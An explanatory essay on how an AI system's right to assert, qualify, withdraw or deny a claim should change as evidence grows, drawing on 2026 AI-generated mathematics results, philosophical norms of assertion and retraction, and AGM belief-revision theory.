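# How an AI system's right to assert a claim should change as public evidence accumulates

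## What it means for a system to have the right to assert a claim

An assertion is a claim that a speaker states as true, without hedging or attributing it to anyone else. A speaker has the right to assert something when the speaker's grounds are good enough, by some stated standard, at the time of speaking. Timing is a particular problem for AI systems, because people rely on their verdicts (assertions or denials) after the developer has finished building them. The public record, meaning the evidence openly available at a given date, including corrections and retraction notices, keeps growing during that time, so grounds that were good enough one month may not be good enough the next.

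Suppose a language model's training data end in June 2026, and in December 2026 a user asks it whether any method can multiply two n-digit integers in fewer than about n log n steps, where log n grows very slowly as n grows. Nearly everything in the training data points to "no". In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven described an algorithm that takes on the order of n log n steps, and according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, which describes what was known before October 2026, theoretical computer scientists "widely suspect" that nothing faster exists. But on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and one of them gave a faster algorithm. The next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, listed it among the results that most interested him and described it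 as breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

The new running time, n(log n)^(1−ε), is only a minute improvement, with ε equal to 2^(−182) in the first write-up, but any positive ε is enough to make the answer "yes". Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the bound "utterly ridiculous" and remarked that most of the other astonishing results in the release were at least supposed to be true, but "this one was not." The model itself did not change between June and December, yet it lost the right to give the answer that its training supports.

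How much it lost depends on the exact sentence. "Integers cannot be multiplied in fewer than n log n steps" was never proven. It rested on expert consensus, which had been wrong about this problem before. According to Scientific American, Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured in 1960 that multiplication needs about n² steps, as many as the method children learn at school, and Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in his audience, refuted him within a week. The model therefore had no right to assert that sentence even in June if the standard is proof, but had the right until October if expert consensus is enough. It could assert "Nobody knows a faster algorithm" in June under either standard, but that sentence was false by December. It could also assert "In June 2026 most specialists believed n log n to be optimal" in June, and it still can.

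### Where a model's claims come from

A model's output draws on four sources of information. The first is training, in which the developer adjusts the model's numerical weights using a very large body of text. The weights hold little or nothing from after the knowledge cutoff, a date that developers state and outside researchers can estimate. The second is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. The third is the instructions that developers, businesses and users write into that input, which often contain facts such as today's date or a product's price. The fourth, in many systems, is stored memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations that the software inserts into later ones.

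After release, the weights stay fixed until the developer ships a further-trained version. Instructions, saved notes and retrieved text can change at any moment, and each can become outdated. A business may write a fact into its instructions in August and forget about it. A note saved in September with the old verdict on multiplication may be loaded into a conversation with a newer model whose training data include the October algorithm. Retrieval brings in whatever the search finds, which may be Aaronson's post or the Scientific American article, where the fastest way to multiply is a mystery "that remains unsolved to this day".

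The right to assert a claim belongs to a system as deployed, with its search tools, instructions and memory, because the material a model is given can take it well beyond its training. Harvey tried to read the new paper, gave up, and asked Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, to explain it. The paper was at most two weeks old. By his account, Fable could read all of it within minutes, starting fresh each time, and answer detailed technical questions about it, and it judged the argument correct. Without the paper, the same model would have had only the old consensus to rely on. Two products built on one model can therefore differ in what they may assert on the same day.

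### Four ways for a verdict to lose its footing

A true claim can become false because the world changes. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of the Chrysler Building, which was the tallest building in the world from 27 May 1930 until the Empire State Building overtook it on 1 May 1931. Anyone who called it the tallest between those dates was right, but the claim had a validity period, a span of time for which it held.

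New evidence can also contradict a claim that was false all along. Computer scientists write ω for the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is roughly the smallest number such that two n×n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence over the decades that ω is 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. The exponent was also 9/4 in 1969, when Volker Strassen published the first method to beat the schoolbook one, so the colleagues' claim was false from the start rather than out of date, and only the evidence about it changed.

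Claims about what is "best known" belong to both kinds, since a discovery both adds evidence about mathematics and changes the state of human knowledge. Such claims can go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371177 in August 2026, and according to *Computational Complexity*, that record lasted about two months. The best known cost of the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, changed twice in seven weeks. OpenAI's October release brought it slightly below n log n, and on 24 November a further OpenAI paper settled the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the smallest possible number of operations in that model grows like n√(log n), ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of log n. A system fully updated in mid-October was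 therefore out of date before December.

A third problem arises when a claim loses its support without being contradicted. On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. A reader could have examined those two at length without finding a new error. A system that had stored any of the three on 6 October would still have had, on 8 October, a document that looked as sound as before. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with protocols for revising and citing the papers, but these help only systems that check for changes.

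Finally, the standard of proof can change even when the evidence does not. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and many readers treat "checked in Lean" as enough to establish a theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, sets a stricter rule for AI-written code, under which readers should run some tests before they accept the check as establishing the theorem. The computer cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of OpenAI's October results and noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended ones. A reader who adopts the stricter rule has to stop asserting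 some theorems until somebody runs the tests, although no one has learned anything new about those theorems.

Standards can also loosen, and a system can gain the right to assert a claim. The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the answers to many optimisation problems, was open until October, and many specialists doubted it. OpenAI's release contains a proof with a Lean certificate. Aaronson wrote that he was "pretty sure" of it, but that almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs. Anyone who thinks a person must follow an argument before others rely on it would have had to wait, while anyone who accepts the computer's check could assert the theorem at once. By the second standard, a model still hedging in December would be failing to assert something it had the right to assert.

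### Keep, qualify, withdraw or deny

When one of these events reaches a verdict, a system has four responses open to it. It can keep the claim. It can qualify it, by adding a hedge, a date or an attribution, which in effect replaces it with a weaker claim. It can withdraw it, which means ceasing to stand behind it without asserting that it is false. Or it can deny it, and a denial is itself an assertion that needs grounds of its own. (Logicians have formal counterparts for some of these moves, chiefly revision, which takes new information in, and contraction, which gives a belief up.)

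A system is right to keep asserting an earlier claim more often than a dramatic new result might suggest. DeepMind's bound puts ω below 2.371177. The new figure of 9/4, or 2.25, is lower, so the bound is still a sound theorem and the system can keep asserting it. The system only has to drop the claim that the bound is the best known.

Harvey's note is a good example of a qualified claim. He is one of the few people who understand every detail of the 2019 algorithm, on which the new one builds. After two weeks of hard work he called the new bound "plausible", said that he had not checked most of the details, and added that he was choosing his words very carefully. The parts he had followed made sense, and he thought that if the argument were broken, one of the thousands of model instances probably examining it would have found the error by then. A Lean proof would have raised his confidence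 greatly if an expert had checked its opening definitions and main statement, but as far as he could tell on 20 October, none existed. A system that reports Harvey's view has to include his hedge and the date. The same applies to OpenAI's own warning about its release, which the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reproduces: "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Withdrawing a claim and denying it are the two acts people most easily confuse. The sign error of 7 October shows that an argument fails, but not that its conclusion is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Leech and colleagues report that 14 proofs in the same release needed repairs, in addition to the three that were withdrawn, and they describe such repairs as normal in research at this level. Once someone repairs a proof, the proof establishes the same theorem, so anyone who had denied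 the theorem on first seeing the gap would have asserted a falsehood.

Probability makes the point exact. Let C be the theorem, and let W be the event that a proof of C appears and turns out to be faulty. Bayes' rule gives the odds on C after W:

P(C | W) / P(not C | W) = [P(W | C) / P(W | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

If faulty proofs turn up as often for true statements as for false ones, discovering that a proof is faulty returns the odds to where they stood before anyone offered it. Suppose a mathematician thought claim C was 60% likely, rose to 97% on seeing a proof, and then learned that a sign error invalidates it. She should return to about 60%, which is far too low to assert C and doesn't justify denying it either. To deny C, she needs evidence that is much more likely if C is false than if it is true. A counterexample is the extreme case, since a true theorem cannot have one.

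The middle bracket need not be exactly 1. If a prover was so strong that it would almost certainly have found a correct proof of any true statement, its failure would count against C. But the evidence would then be the failed search, and using it would require an argument that the prover is that strong. OpenAI's model is a remarkable prover, but it produced results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, so its failure on any one of them is weak evidence.

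The events narrow the possible responses but do not fully determine them. Contradicting evidence can justify denying a claim if it is strong enough. So can a change in the world, at least when the claim is in the present tense. For example, the Chrysler Building was the tallest building in 1930, but it no longer is. Lost support justifies withdrawing a claim unless other support remains. A stricter standard can justify qualifying or withdrawing a claim, but never denying it on that basis alone, because the standard adds no evidence against the claim.

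### Right then, and right now

Whether a speaker had the right to assert a claim in the past and whether the claim may be asserted now are separate questions. The first depends on the public record and the accepted standard on the day the speaker spoke, and the second depends on today's. A claim can pass either test and fail the other. Someone who insisted in June 2026 that integers can be multiplied in fewer than n log n steps was correct about the mathematics but had no adequate grounds for saying so, while anyone may say it in December. Aaronson reports that he used to voice scepticism when colleagues declared that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is 2, although he had no strong argument that it is larger. His doubt was justified, but a flat assertion that ω exceeds 2 would not have been justified at the time, even though it has turned out to be true.

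The distinction excuses the model in the opening case less than one might expect. Its verdict rests on the public record as of June, its record date, but it gives the answer in December to a user who relies on it then. If the model says "No faster algorithm is known", it is making a claim about December from a June record. The record does support "As of June 2026, no faster algorithm was known", and this wording also warns the user that there may be something newer to look up. A system need not apologise for an answer that was right when it gave it in June, but if the answer no longer holds and people are still reading and acting on it, somebody may need to tell them.

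Anyone writing a rule for how the right to assert a claim changes with the evidence has to decide what standard the grounds must meet, whether a speaker can lose the right through evidence the speaker has never seen, and which other beliefs should go when one does. They also have to decide how much evidence should overturn a verdict when more will arrive next week, and who should set that bar for AI systems. Journals and fact-checkers have long had to withdraw what they have published, and we can learn from their successes and failures. Some of the questions about the models are factual: how recent their knowledge really is, whether corrections and retractions reach them, and whether their answers change when the evidence does. The rest are design questions about how a system should date its verdicts, keep track of their versions and withdraw them.

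## Philosophical rules for asserting and for taking an assertion back

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how good a speaker's grounds must be to assert something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, Timothy Williamson opened the debate by proposing a single norm of the form "assert p only if p has property C", and most of the dispute since has been about what C is. The candidates include knowledge, truth, justification, belief and certainty. New evidence can remove some of these without affecting others, so the choice of norm determines when a speaker loses the right to assert.

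One case shows how these rules differ. In June 2026, a lecturer who has read the literature on integer multiplication relies on the expert consensus to tell her students that no algorithm can take fewer than n log n steps. In October, OpenAI's algorithm shows that her claim was false.

### Four standards for speaking

Williamson argues that a speaker should assert only what they know. One of his main arguments concerns the sentence "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining", which may well be true but which nobody can properly assert. The knowledge norm explains why. To assert the sentence properly, the speaker would have to know both parts. But if they know the second part, it is true, so they don't know that it is raining, which contradicts their knowing the first part. Williamson also argues that high probability doesn't seem to be enough for assertion, because telling someone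 "Your ticket did not win" purely because of the odds seems wrong however many tickets were in the lottery. A further argument, that "How do you know that?" is a fair reply to an assertion, is weaker, because "Are you sure?" is just as natural a reply and the same reasoning would make certainty the norm.

Since nobody can know a falsehood, the lecturer broke the knowledge norm in June. In October she learned that she had never had the right to make the claim. Keith DeRose softens this result by distinguishing primary propriety, which means keeping the rule, from secondary propriety, which means having good reason to think one is keeping it. The lecturer's statement was secondarily proper until October. Critics reply that if good reasons make a speaker blameless, the norm might as well require good reasons instead of knowledge. Either way, a speaker who has to answer before the later evidence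 arrives can only check her reasons.

Jennifer Lackey's norm requires only that it be reasonable for speakers to believe what they assert. In her best-known example, Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution, tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella seems to speak properly, even though she doesn't believe what she asserts and so doesn't know it. By Lackey's standard, the lecturer had the right in June and lost it in October, as one would expect if the right depends on evidence.

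Exactly when the lecturer loses her right to assert the claim depends on what counts as her evidence. Mikkel Gerken holds that a speaker is justified only if she could state her reasons, and on that view a manuscript she has never heard of does not affect her right. On an account that includes evidence she ought to have looked up, she would lose it sooner. How much justification she needs may also vary with the stakes. In the Encyclopedia's example, a host half-remembers that a frozen curry is vegan. He may say "There is no cheese in this curry" to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but not to one with a deadly allergy.

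Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that all of these standards are too strict for ordinary talk. Suppose Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner. If asked, he can say "He'll bring Indian." Or suppose Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. It seems fine to say "It'll be Claire," although her chance of winning is only one in four. A quiz contestant who has just admitted that he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began may still answer "The war started in 1760." Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that speakers should say what they believe, and that believing something takes little evidence if the belief is informative enough.

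Mandelkern and Dorst reject the objection that these are guesses and predictions rather than assertions. They answer that nobody has drawn that line without assuming the strict norms in advance, and that adding "but I don't know it" to any of these statements sounds odd. They also think the standard varies with context, which matters more for AI systems than whether we call a statement a guess or an assertion. Everyone watching the quiz knows that the contestant is guessing, while a user who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually expects something better than a guess. Under the weak norm, the lecturer could keep asserting her claim until she stopped believing it. The mathematician of the previous section, whose confidence in C fell back to 60% when a proof failed, could still say "C is true" among colleagues trading hunches, though hardly in a reference work.

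According to Robert Brandom, a speaker who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it against legitimate challenges and authorises her hearers to assert whatever follows from it. The lecturer could meet a challenge in June by citing the literature, but in October a student who has read OpenAI's announcement can raise one that the lecturer cannot meet, and she then has to give the claim up. Michael Rescorla goes further and holds that no norm governs making an assertion, and that the speaker's only duty is to defend or retract it when somebody objects. Both accounts allow the right to assert a claim to change over time, but the duty to withdraw it begins with a challenge, and many people who receive an outdated answer never raise one.

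### What ordinary speakers think

Experiments can test these norms if the aim is to describe how people use assertion. In the first of six experiments that John Turri published in 2013, Maria's inventory lists a 1990 Rolex, but she doesn't own one and doesn't know that the inventory is wrong. A guest asks whether she has one. Participants overwhelmingly answered that she should not say yes, which favours knowledge or truth as the norm. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, review later studies and reach the opposite conclusion. Maria knew that her inventory was sometimes wrong, which weakened her grounds for saying yes. The word "should" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a speaker's obligations or to what would achieve her aims. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the experiment, asked participants which they had meant, and found that most had meant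 what would achieve Maria's aims.

Once researchers removed these problems, most participants approved of false claims that were well supported and rejected true claims that were unsupported. Markus Kneer found the same pattern among Japanese, German and American speakers.

Defenders of the knowledge norm can say that participants were excusing an innocent mistake. Turri and Peter Blouw had measured that tendency in other settings and found that when someone breaks a rule blamelessly, between 49% and 56% of people deny that the person broke it. A much larger share approved of unlucky assertions. Marsili and Wiegmann also let participants answer that the speaker had broken a norm inadvertently, and almost nobody chose that option. Kneer and Marsili each ran some of the studies they review, so they are parties to the dispute, and the participants judged everyday conversations between people.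 Still, the results are decent evidence that the lecturer had the right to speak in June, as most people understand that right.

### Warrant that survives everything

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) Crispin Wright described a stronger property that the lecturer's claim lacked. A claim is superassertible if someone has, or could obtain, a warrant for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any addition to or improvement of the information. Let W(i, p) mean that a body of information i warrants p, and let j ≥ i mean that j extends or improves on i. To assert p today on information i, a speaker needs only W(i, p). For p to be superassertible,

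there must be some attainable i such that W(j, p) holds for every j ≥ i.

No speaker can verify this when she speaks, because "every j" includes evidence that nobody has gathered yet. The lecturer could have spent all of June checking her sources without finding the October algorithm. A correct proof provides a lasting warrant, but her confidence that the proof is correct still rests on checks that a closer reading might show to be mistaken.

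A claim can lose its warrant and still be superassertible, because the definition requires only that some body of information provide a warrant that further information would not overturn. If a reader finds a gap in a proof and a colleague repairs it a month later, the theorem lacks support for that month but may have been superassertible throughout. Wright introduced the notion as a possible account of truth in areas such as morals and comedy. It usefully describes what speakers hope for, but a system told to assert only superassertible claims would have no way to check whether a claim qualified.

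### When a speaker has to take a claim back

Because no warrant guarantees that a claim is true, speakers also need a rule for taking assertions back. *Relativism and Retraction* examines John MacFarlane's Retraction Rule, which applies to a speaker who asserted p in one context, c1, and is now in another, c2. She must retract the assertion, if she hasn't already, when p "is not true as used at c1 and assessed from c2." The phrase "assessed from c2" reflects MacFarlane's relativism, the view that the truth of some claims depends on the standpoint of whoever is judging them. As a child, MacFarlane said "Fish sticks are tasty." As an adult with different tastes, he judges that claim false and thinks he should take it back.

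The truth of a claim about integer multiplication doesn't depend on the judge's standpoint, so the rule simply requires speakers to retract such a claim if it was untrue. The lecturer therefore has to retract. Someone who said in 1930 that the Chrysler Building was the tallest building in the world doesn't have to retract, because the sentence was true when they said it.

Marques (2018), in *Retractions*, denies that speakers have any such obligation to retract, or that a retraction rule is part of what makes assertion the act it is. She no longer finds the children's cartoon *Pocoyo* funny, but sees no reason to say that she was wrong to find it funny at the age of three. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies give a similar example with a hedged claim. Alex says that Billy's keys might be in the drawer. Billy finds the drawer empty, but Alex doesn't take back his claim, since he said only that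 they might be there. *Relativism and Retraction* responds to such cases by limiting the rule to certain kinds of conversation, which preserves the rule but leaves its scope unsettled.

The experiments mostly support Marques. In one by Kneer, five-year-old John tells his sister Sally that fish sticks are delicious, but twenty years later he no longer likes them. Some participants read that Sally calls his old claim false, and others read that she says he is required to take it back. On average, both groups disagreed with her.

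Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin gave people a story in which Sally says either that Joe might be in Boston or that he is in Boston. An email then shows that he is in Berkeley. Each participant saw one version and rated one statement on a seven-point scale, either that what Sally said was false or that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. People did not regard the "might" claim as false, yet they thought it appropriate for her to take it back. When Kneer repeated the study and asked whether Sally was *required* to take the claim back, people did not think she was.

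These results count against MacFarlane's relativism more than against a duty to correct factual errors, because the disputed cases concern taste or mere possibility. The lecturer's flat claim resembles only the comparison sentence, "Joe is in Boston." Kneer and Marsili extend the conclusion to factual claims by arguing that if a false but well-supported assertion breaks no norm, retracting it is fitting, because it missed its aim, but not compulsory. That may be right about the rules of assertion, but a doctor who learns that her advice was wrong would still have to tell the patient, who might otherwise come to harm. The setting may also matter. Manuel Almagro and colleagues found more agreement that a speaker needs to retract in public than in private, although their example, calling a future award-winning basketball player "lousy", may also have prompted judgments about unkindness.

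### What taking back undoes

Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, describes retraction as an act performed on an earlier act. An assertion commits the speaker to having reasons and entitles others to ask for them. A retraction ends that commitment and entitlement from then on, but it doesn't change the fact that the assertion was made or undo what it caused. If the lecturer retracts in October, her students can no longer demand that she defend the claim, but the essays they wrote in July remain as they were. She also doesn't have to admit fault. In Caponetto's example, a speaker says that Tom is coming to dinner, relying on Tom's promise, and takes it back when Tom's car breaks down.

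Two of the conditions for a retraction are demanding for anyone who answers many people. First, speakers can retract only their own acts. By this reasoning, a journal that retracts a paper takes back only its own act of publishing, and the author remains committed to the claims. Second, a retraction has no effect unless the relevant audience recognises it. A philosopher who changes her mind about a published claim cannot retract it by telling a friend in a bar, because her commitment was to her scholarly community.

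Not repeating a claim is therefore not a retraction, as *Relativism and Retraction* also argues. A developer who quietly replaces a model so that it stops giving an old answer has not retracted that answer for the users who already received it. Caponetto adds that a speaker who retracts a claim must afterwards behave consistently with the retraction. A system that withdraws a claim in one conversation and relies on it in the next would be retracting defectively at best.

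### Lost support with the truth unknown

MacFarlane's rule requires a speaker to retract an assertion only if it is untrue. Suppose someone asserted a theorem on 6 October based on one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day, and nobody yet knows whether the theorem is true. She has nothing left to support it, but if it is true, the rule does not require her to retract. Because she cannot tell whether it is true, the rule gives her no guidance.

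A commitment account, such as the one MacFarlane himself gave in 2003, does better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to giving adequate grounds when someone properly challenges her, or to referring the challenger to another person whose word she relied on. She can escape this obligation only by withdrawing the assertion. If a student now asks for the proof, she has none to give and can no longer refer the student to OpenAI, so unless she has independent grounds she must withdraw the assertion, even if the theorem is true.

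Knobe and Yalcin's explanation of their Boston result offers a way to cover the remaining cases, in which nobody asks. They suggest that speakers retract a claim mainly to signal that they no longer want others in the conversation to take it for granted. In a later version of this idea, which Kneer and Marsili find plausible, it is fitting to retract a claim that would be inappropriate to make now. This test applies as soon as the claim loses its support, even if nobody has challenged it or settled whether it is true, but so far it shows only that retraction is fitting. A rule for AI systems could make retraction compulsory by treating a public notice that a work has been withdrawn as a standing challenge to everyone who relied on it.

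### Whether any of this applies to a machine

All these rules are for speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is one. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, present the question as a dilemma. Chatbots seem to make assertions. They have the function of informing people, they switch between stating facts and telling stories, and they often defend their claims or take them back when challenged. Anyone who denies that chatbots assert has to explain this appearance. Anyone who accepts it has to answer doubts about whether chatbots understand what they produce, have beliefs and intentions, keep track of other minds, or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

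*The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar is making an assertion and presenting itself as in a position to know. If so, the norms of assertion apply directly to the model. By Lackey's standard, it never had the right to make the claim and should withdraw it even if the meeting turns out to be at 3 PM.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current systems cannot assert because nobody can sanction them. On Williams and Bayne's account, people can sanction a speaker only if they can track its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that today's models have interests that a loss of credibility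 could damage. They compare these models to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaint button, because the presses correct the thermometer without holding it to account.

Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is on the way to asserting something, and they regard chatbots as "proto-asserters" in a similar sense, because chatbots have some of the abilities assertion requires, and only to a degree. People can then judge a chatbot's answers by the norms of assertion and expect it to respond to correction, but it would be rash to make the system solely responsible for correcting its answers.

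An exchange in *beyond bullshit* gives one reason to be cautious about treating an AI system's apology as a retraction. A user began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an answer it gave "the other day" was wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, but it didn't identify any claim, so by Caponetto's account it took nothing back.

Another proposal is that a person or company asserts through the machine. Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department whose system issues traffic fines that the department stands behind. Because the commitment is the department's, Caponetto's conditions imply that only the department can retract a fine, and that the retraction has to reach the driver. Likewise, if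 a user sends out a chatbot's paragraph under her own name, a later correction by the model doesn't withdraw her assertion. Williams and Bayne object that ordinary chatbot conversations have no obvious principal, because no human chose or endorsed the words. The proposal doesn't identify anyone who could retract a claim made in those conversations.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, concludes that present-day models cannot assert. He argues that to assert is to be able to pass on knowledge as a cooperative speaker does, and that a cooperative speaker respects her hearer by taking proper account of the hearer's goals in the conversation. This respect calls for respect in return. Because we owe language models none, he argues, they cannot respect us and so are not cooperative speakers. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks we might owe models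 some respect, and Almotahari grants that other people may use "assertion" more broadly. He suggests that models may be more like reliable clocks, from which people learn things without being told them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking with a chatbot as a form of make-believe, which also leaves no literal assertion to retract.

Even then, most of the standards for correction remain usable. Lackey's norm doesn't depend on what the speaker believes, so a developer can ask whether the available evidence makes a sentence reasonable to believe without deciding whether the model believes anything. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes requiring a certificate for flat claims by machines. People who repeat a chatbot's answer also make assertions, and they lose the right to them when the evidence changes. If a developer learns that thousands of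 users have received an answer that no longer has any support, it has the same reason to tell them as the owner of a stopped station clock has to put up a sign.

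## Formal models of belief change when evidence is added, replaced or removed

A speaker who withdraws one claim usually has to give up others that depended on it. Someone who trusted one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October may already have drawn corollaries from it and advised a colleague to build on them. Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have studied which beliefs to give up in such cases and which to keep. Most of their work starts from the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory grew partly out of attempts to model changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

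### Adding, removing and replacing a belief

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K. Cn(A) is the set of all sentences that follow logically from a set of sentences A. K is a *belief set* if it contains all its own consequences, so that K = Cn(K). Nobody believes every consequence of what they believe, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as the sentences a person is committed to believing, much as Brandom treats assertion as a commitment.

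The theory has three operations. Expansion, K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K÷p, removes p and adds nothing. Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

In these terms, withdrawing a claim p is contraction by p, and denying it is revision by ¬p ("not p"). Qualifying a claim corresponds to *replacement*, a later addition to the theory, which removes p and adds another sentence q. For example, a system performs a replacement when it adds a date to "No faster algorithm is known." Replacement cannot remove p if q implies p, because adding q would restore p, but a properly weakened claim does not imply the original.

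For each operation, AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational result should meet, but it does not prescribe a single result. Contraction has six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K÷p | The unwanted belief goes. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | Nothing new comes in. |
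| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | Removing an absent belief changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K÷p = K÷q | The wording makes no difference. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Removing p and adding it back restores every old belief. |

The six for revision run parallel, with a consistency requirement in place of Recovery.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
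| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The new belief always goes in. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Nothing else enters except what follows from p and the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p conflicts with nothing, nothing goes. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K∗p | The result contains no contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | The wording makes no difference. |

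Revision and contraction each also have two supplementary postulates about "p and q", written p∧q. For revision, K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q, and the converse holds whenever q is compatible with K∗p. In that case, revising by p∧q has the same effect as revising by p and then adding q. For contraction, a belief that survives the removal of p and also survives the removal of q must survive the removal of p∧q. If removing p∧q makes the agent give up p, every belief she keeps must also survive the removal of p alone.

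The Levi identity links the two operations:

K∗p = (K÷¬p) + p

To accept p, a person first gives up ¬p and then adds p. So anyone who comes to deny a claim she used to believe must first withdraw it. At that point she believes neither the claim nor its negation, and she needs evidence against the claim before she can deny it. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts justified withdrawal but not denial.

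People usually stop believing something because they have learned something else. Critics of the inclusion postulate, which bars contraction from adding beliefs, argue that the result should include this new information. When a journal retracts a paper, for example, a reader loses a belief but learns that the journal retracted it. A system that only removed the belief would stop making the claim but could not tell a user why.

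### Deciding what to give up

Logic alone rarely determines which beliefs to give up. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field from its beginnings in computing, gives the example of a person who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. At least one of her three original beliefs is wrong, but logic doesn't determine which.

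The AGM method starts with remainders, the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence. Some remainders lack John's birthplace, some lack Pedro's, and some lack the claim that the men are compatriots. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps only the beliefs that all of those share. If she cannot decide whether to doubt Pedro's birthplace or the claim about compatriots, she suspends both. This procedure is called *partial meet contraction*. The theory's central theorem is that an operation on a belief set satisfies the six contraction postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

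Gärdenfors proposed a ranking, *epistemic entrenchment*, to guide the choice. More entrenched beliefs are more useful in inquiry, and a person should give up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature, for example, should generally outrank single facts, because they explain more. Write p ≤ q when p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q when it is less entrenched. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

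- If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- If p implies q, then p ≤ q, since nobody can give up q and still keep p.
- Either p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q, so a conjunction is as secure as its weaker part.
- As long as K is consistent, the sentences outside K, and only those, rank lowest.
- Only logical truths rank highest.

Unless p is a logical truth, removing p then leaves a belief q in place exactly when p < p∨q, where p∨q means "p or q". Every belief that outranks p is therefore kept. If p < q, the second condition gives q ≤ p∨q, because q implies p∨q, and so p < p∨q.

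A belief q that ranks below p can also be kept when p is removed, provided "p or q" is more secure than p. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a simpler rule, *severe withdrawal*, which keeps q only if q ranks above p. Two beliefs cannot each rank above the other, so in any pair there is at least one whose removal also removes the other, even if the two are unrelated. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of them.

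According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person could respond to any fact that contradicts her beliefs by discarding everything she believes except that fact and its consequences, and still satisfy AGM's revision postulates. A medical reference system could likewise comply while discarding the rest of its medical information after one contradictory correction. Rohit Parikh and others have added conditions that divide a belief set into parts with no shared vocabulary and limit each change to the parts it concerns. A developer who adopts AGM needs a condition of this kind, because the basic theory rules out only some bad changes.

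### Cleopatra's children

Recovery is the most disputed postulate, but it suits some cases well. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, returns to her earlier state of belief. Likewise, if a journal retracts a paper because of a clerical mistake and reinstates it the next day, readers should regain everything they had learned from it.

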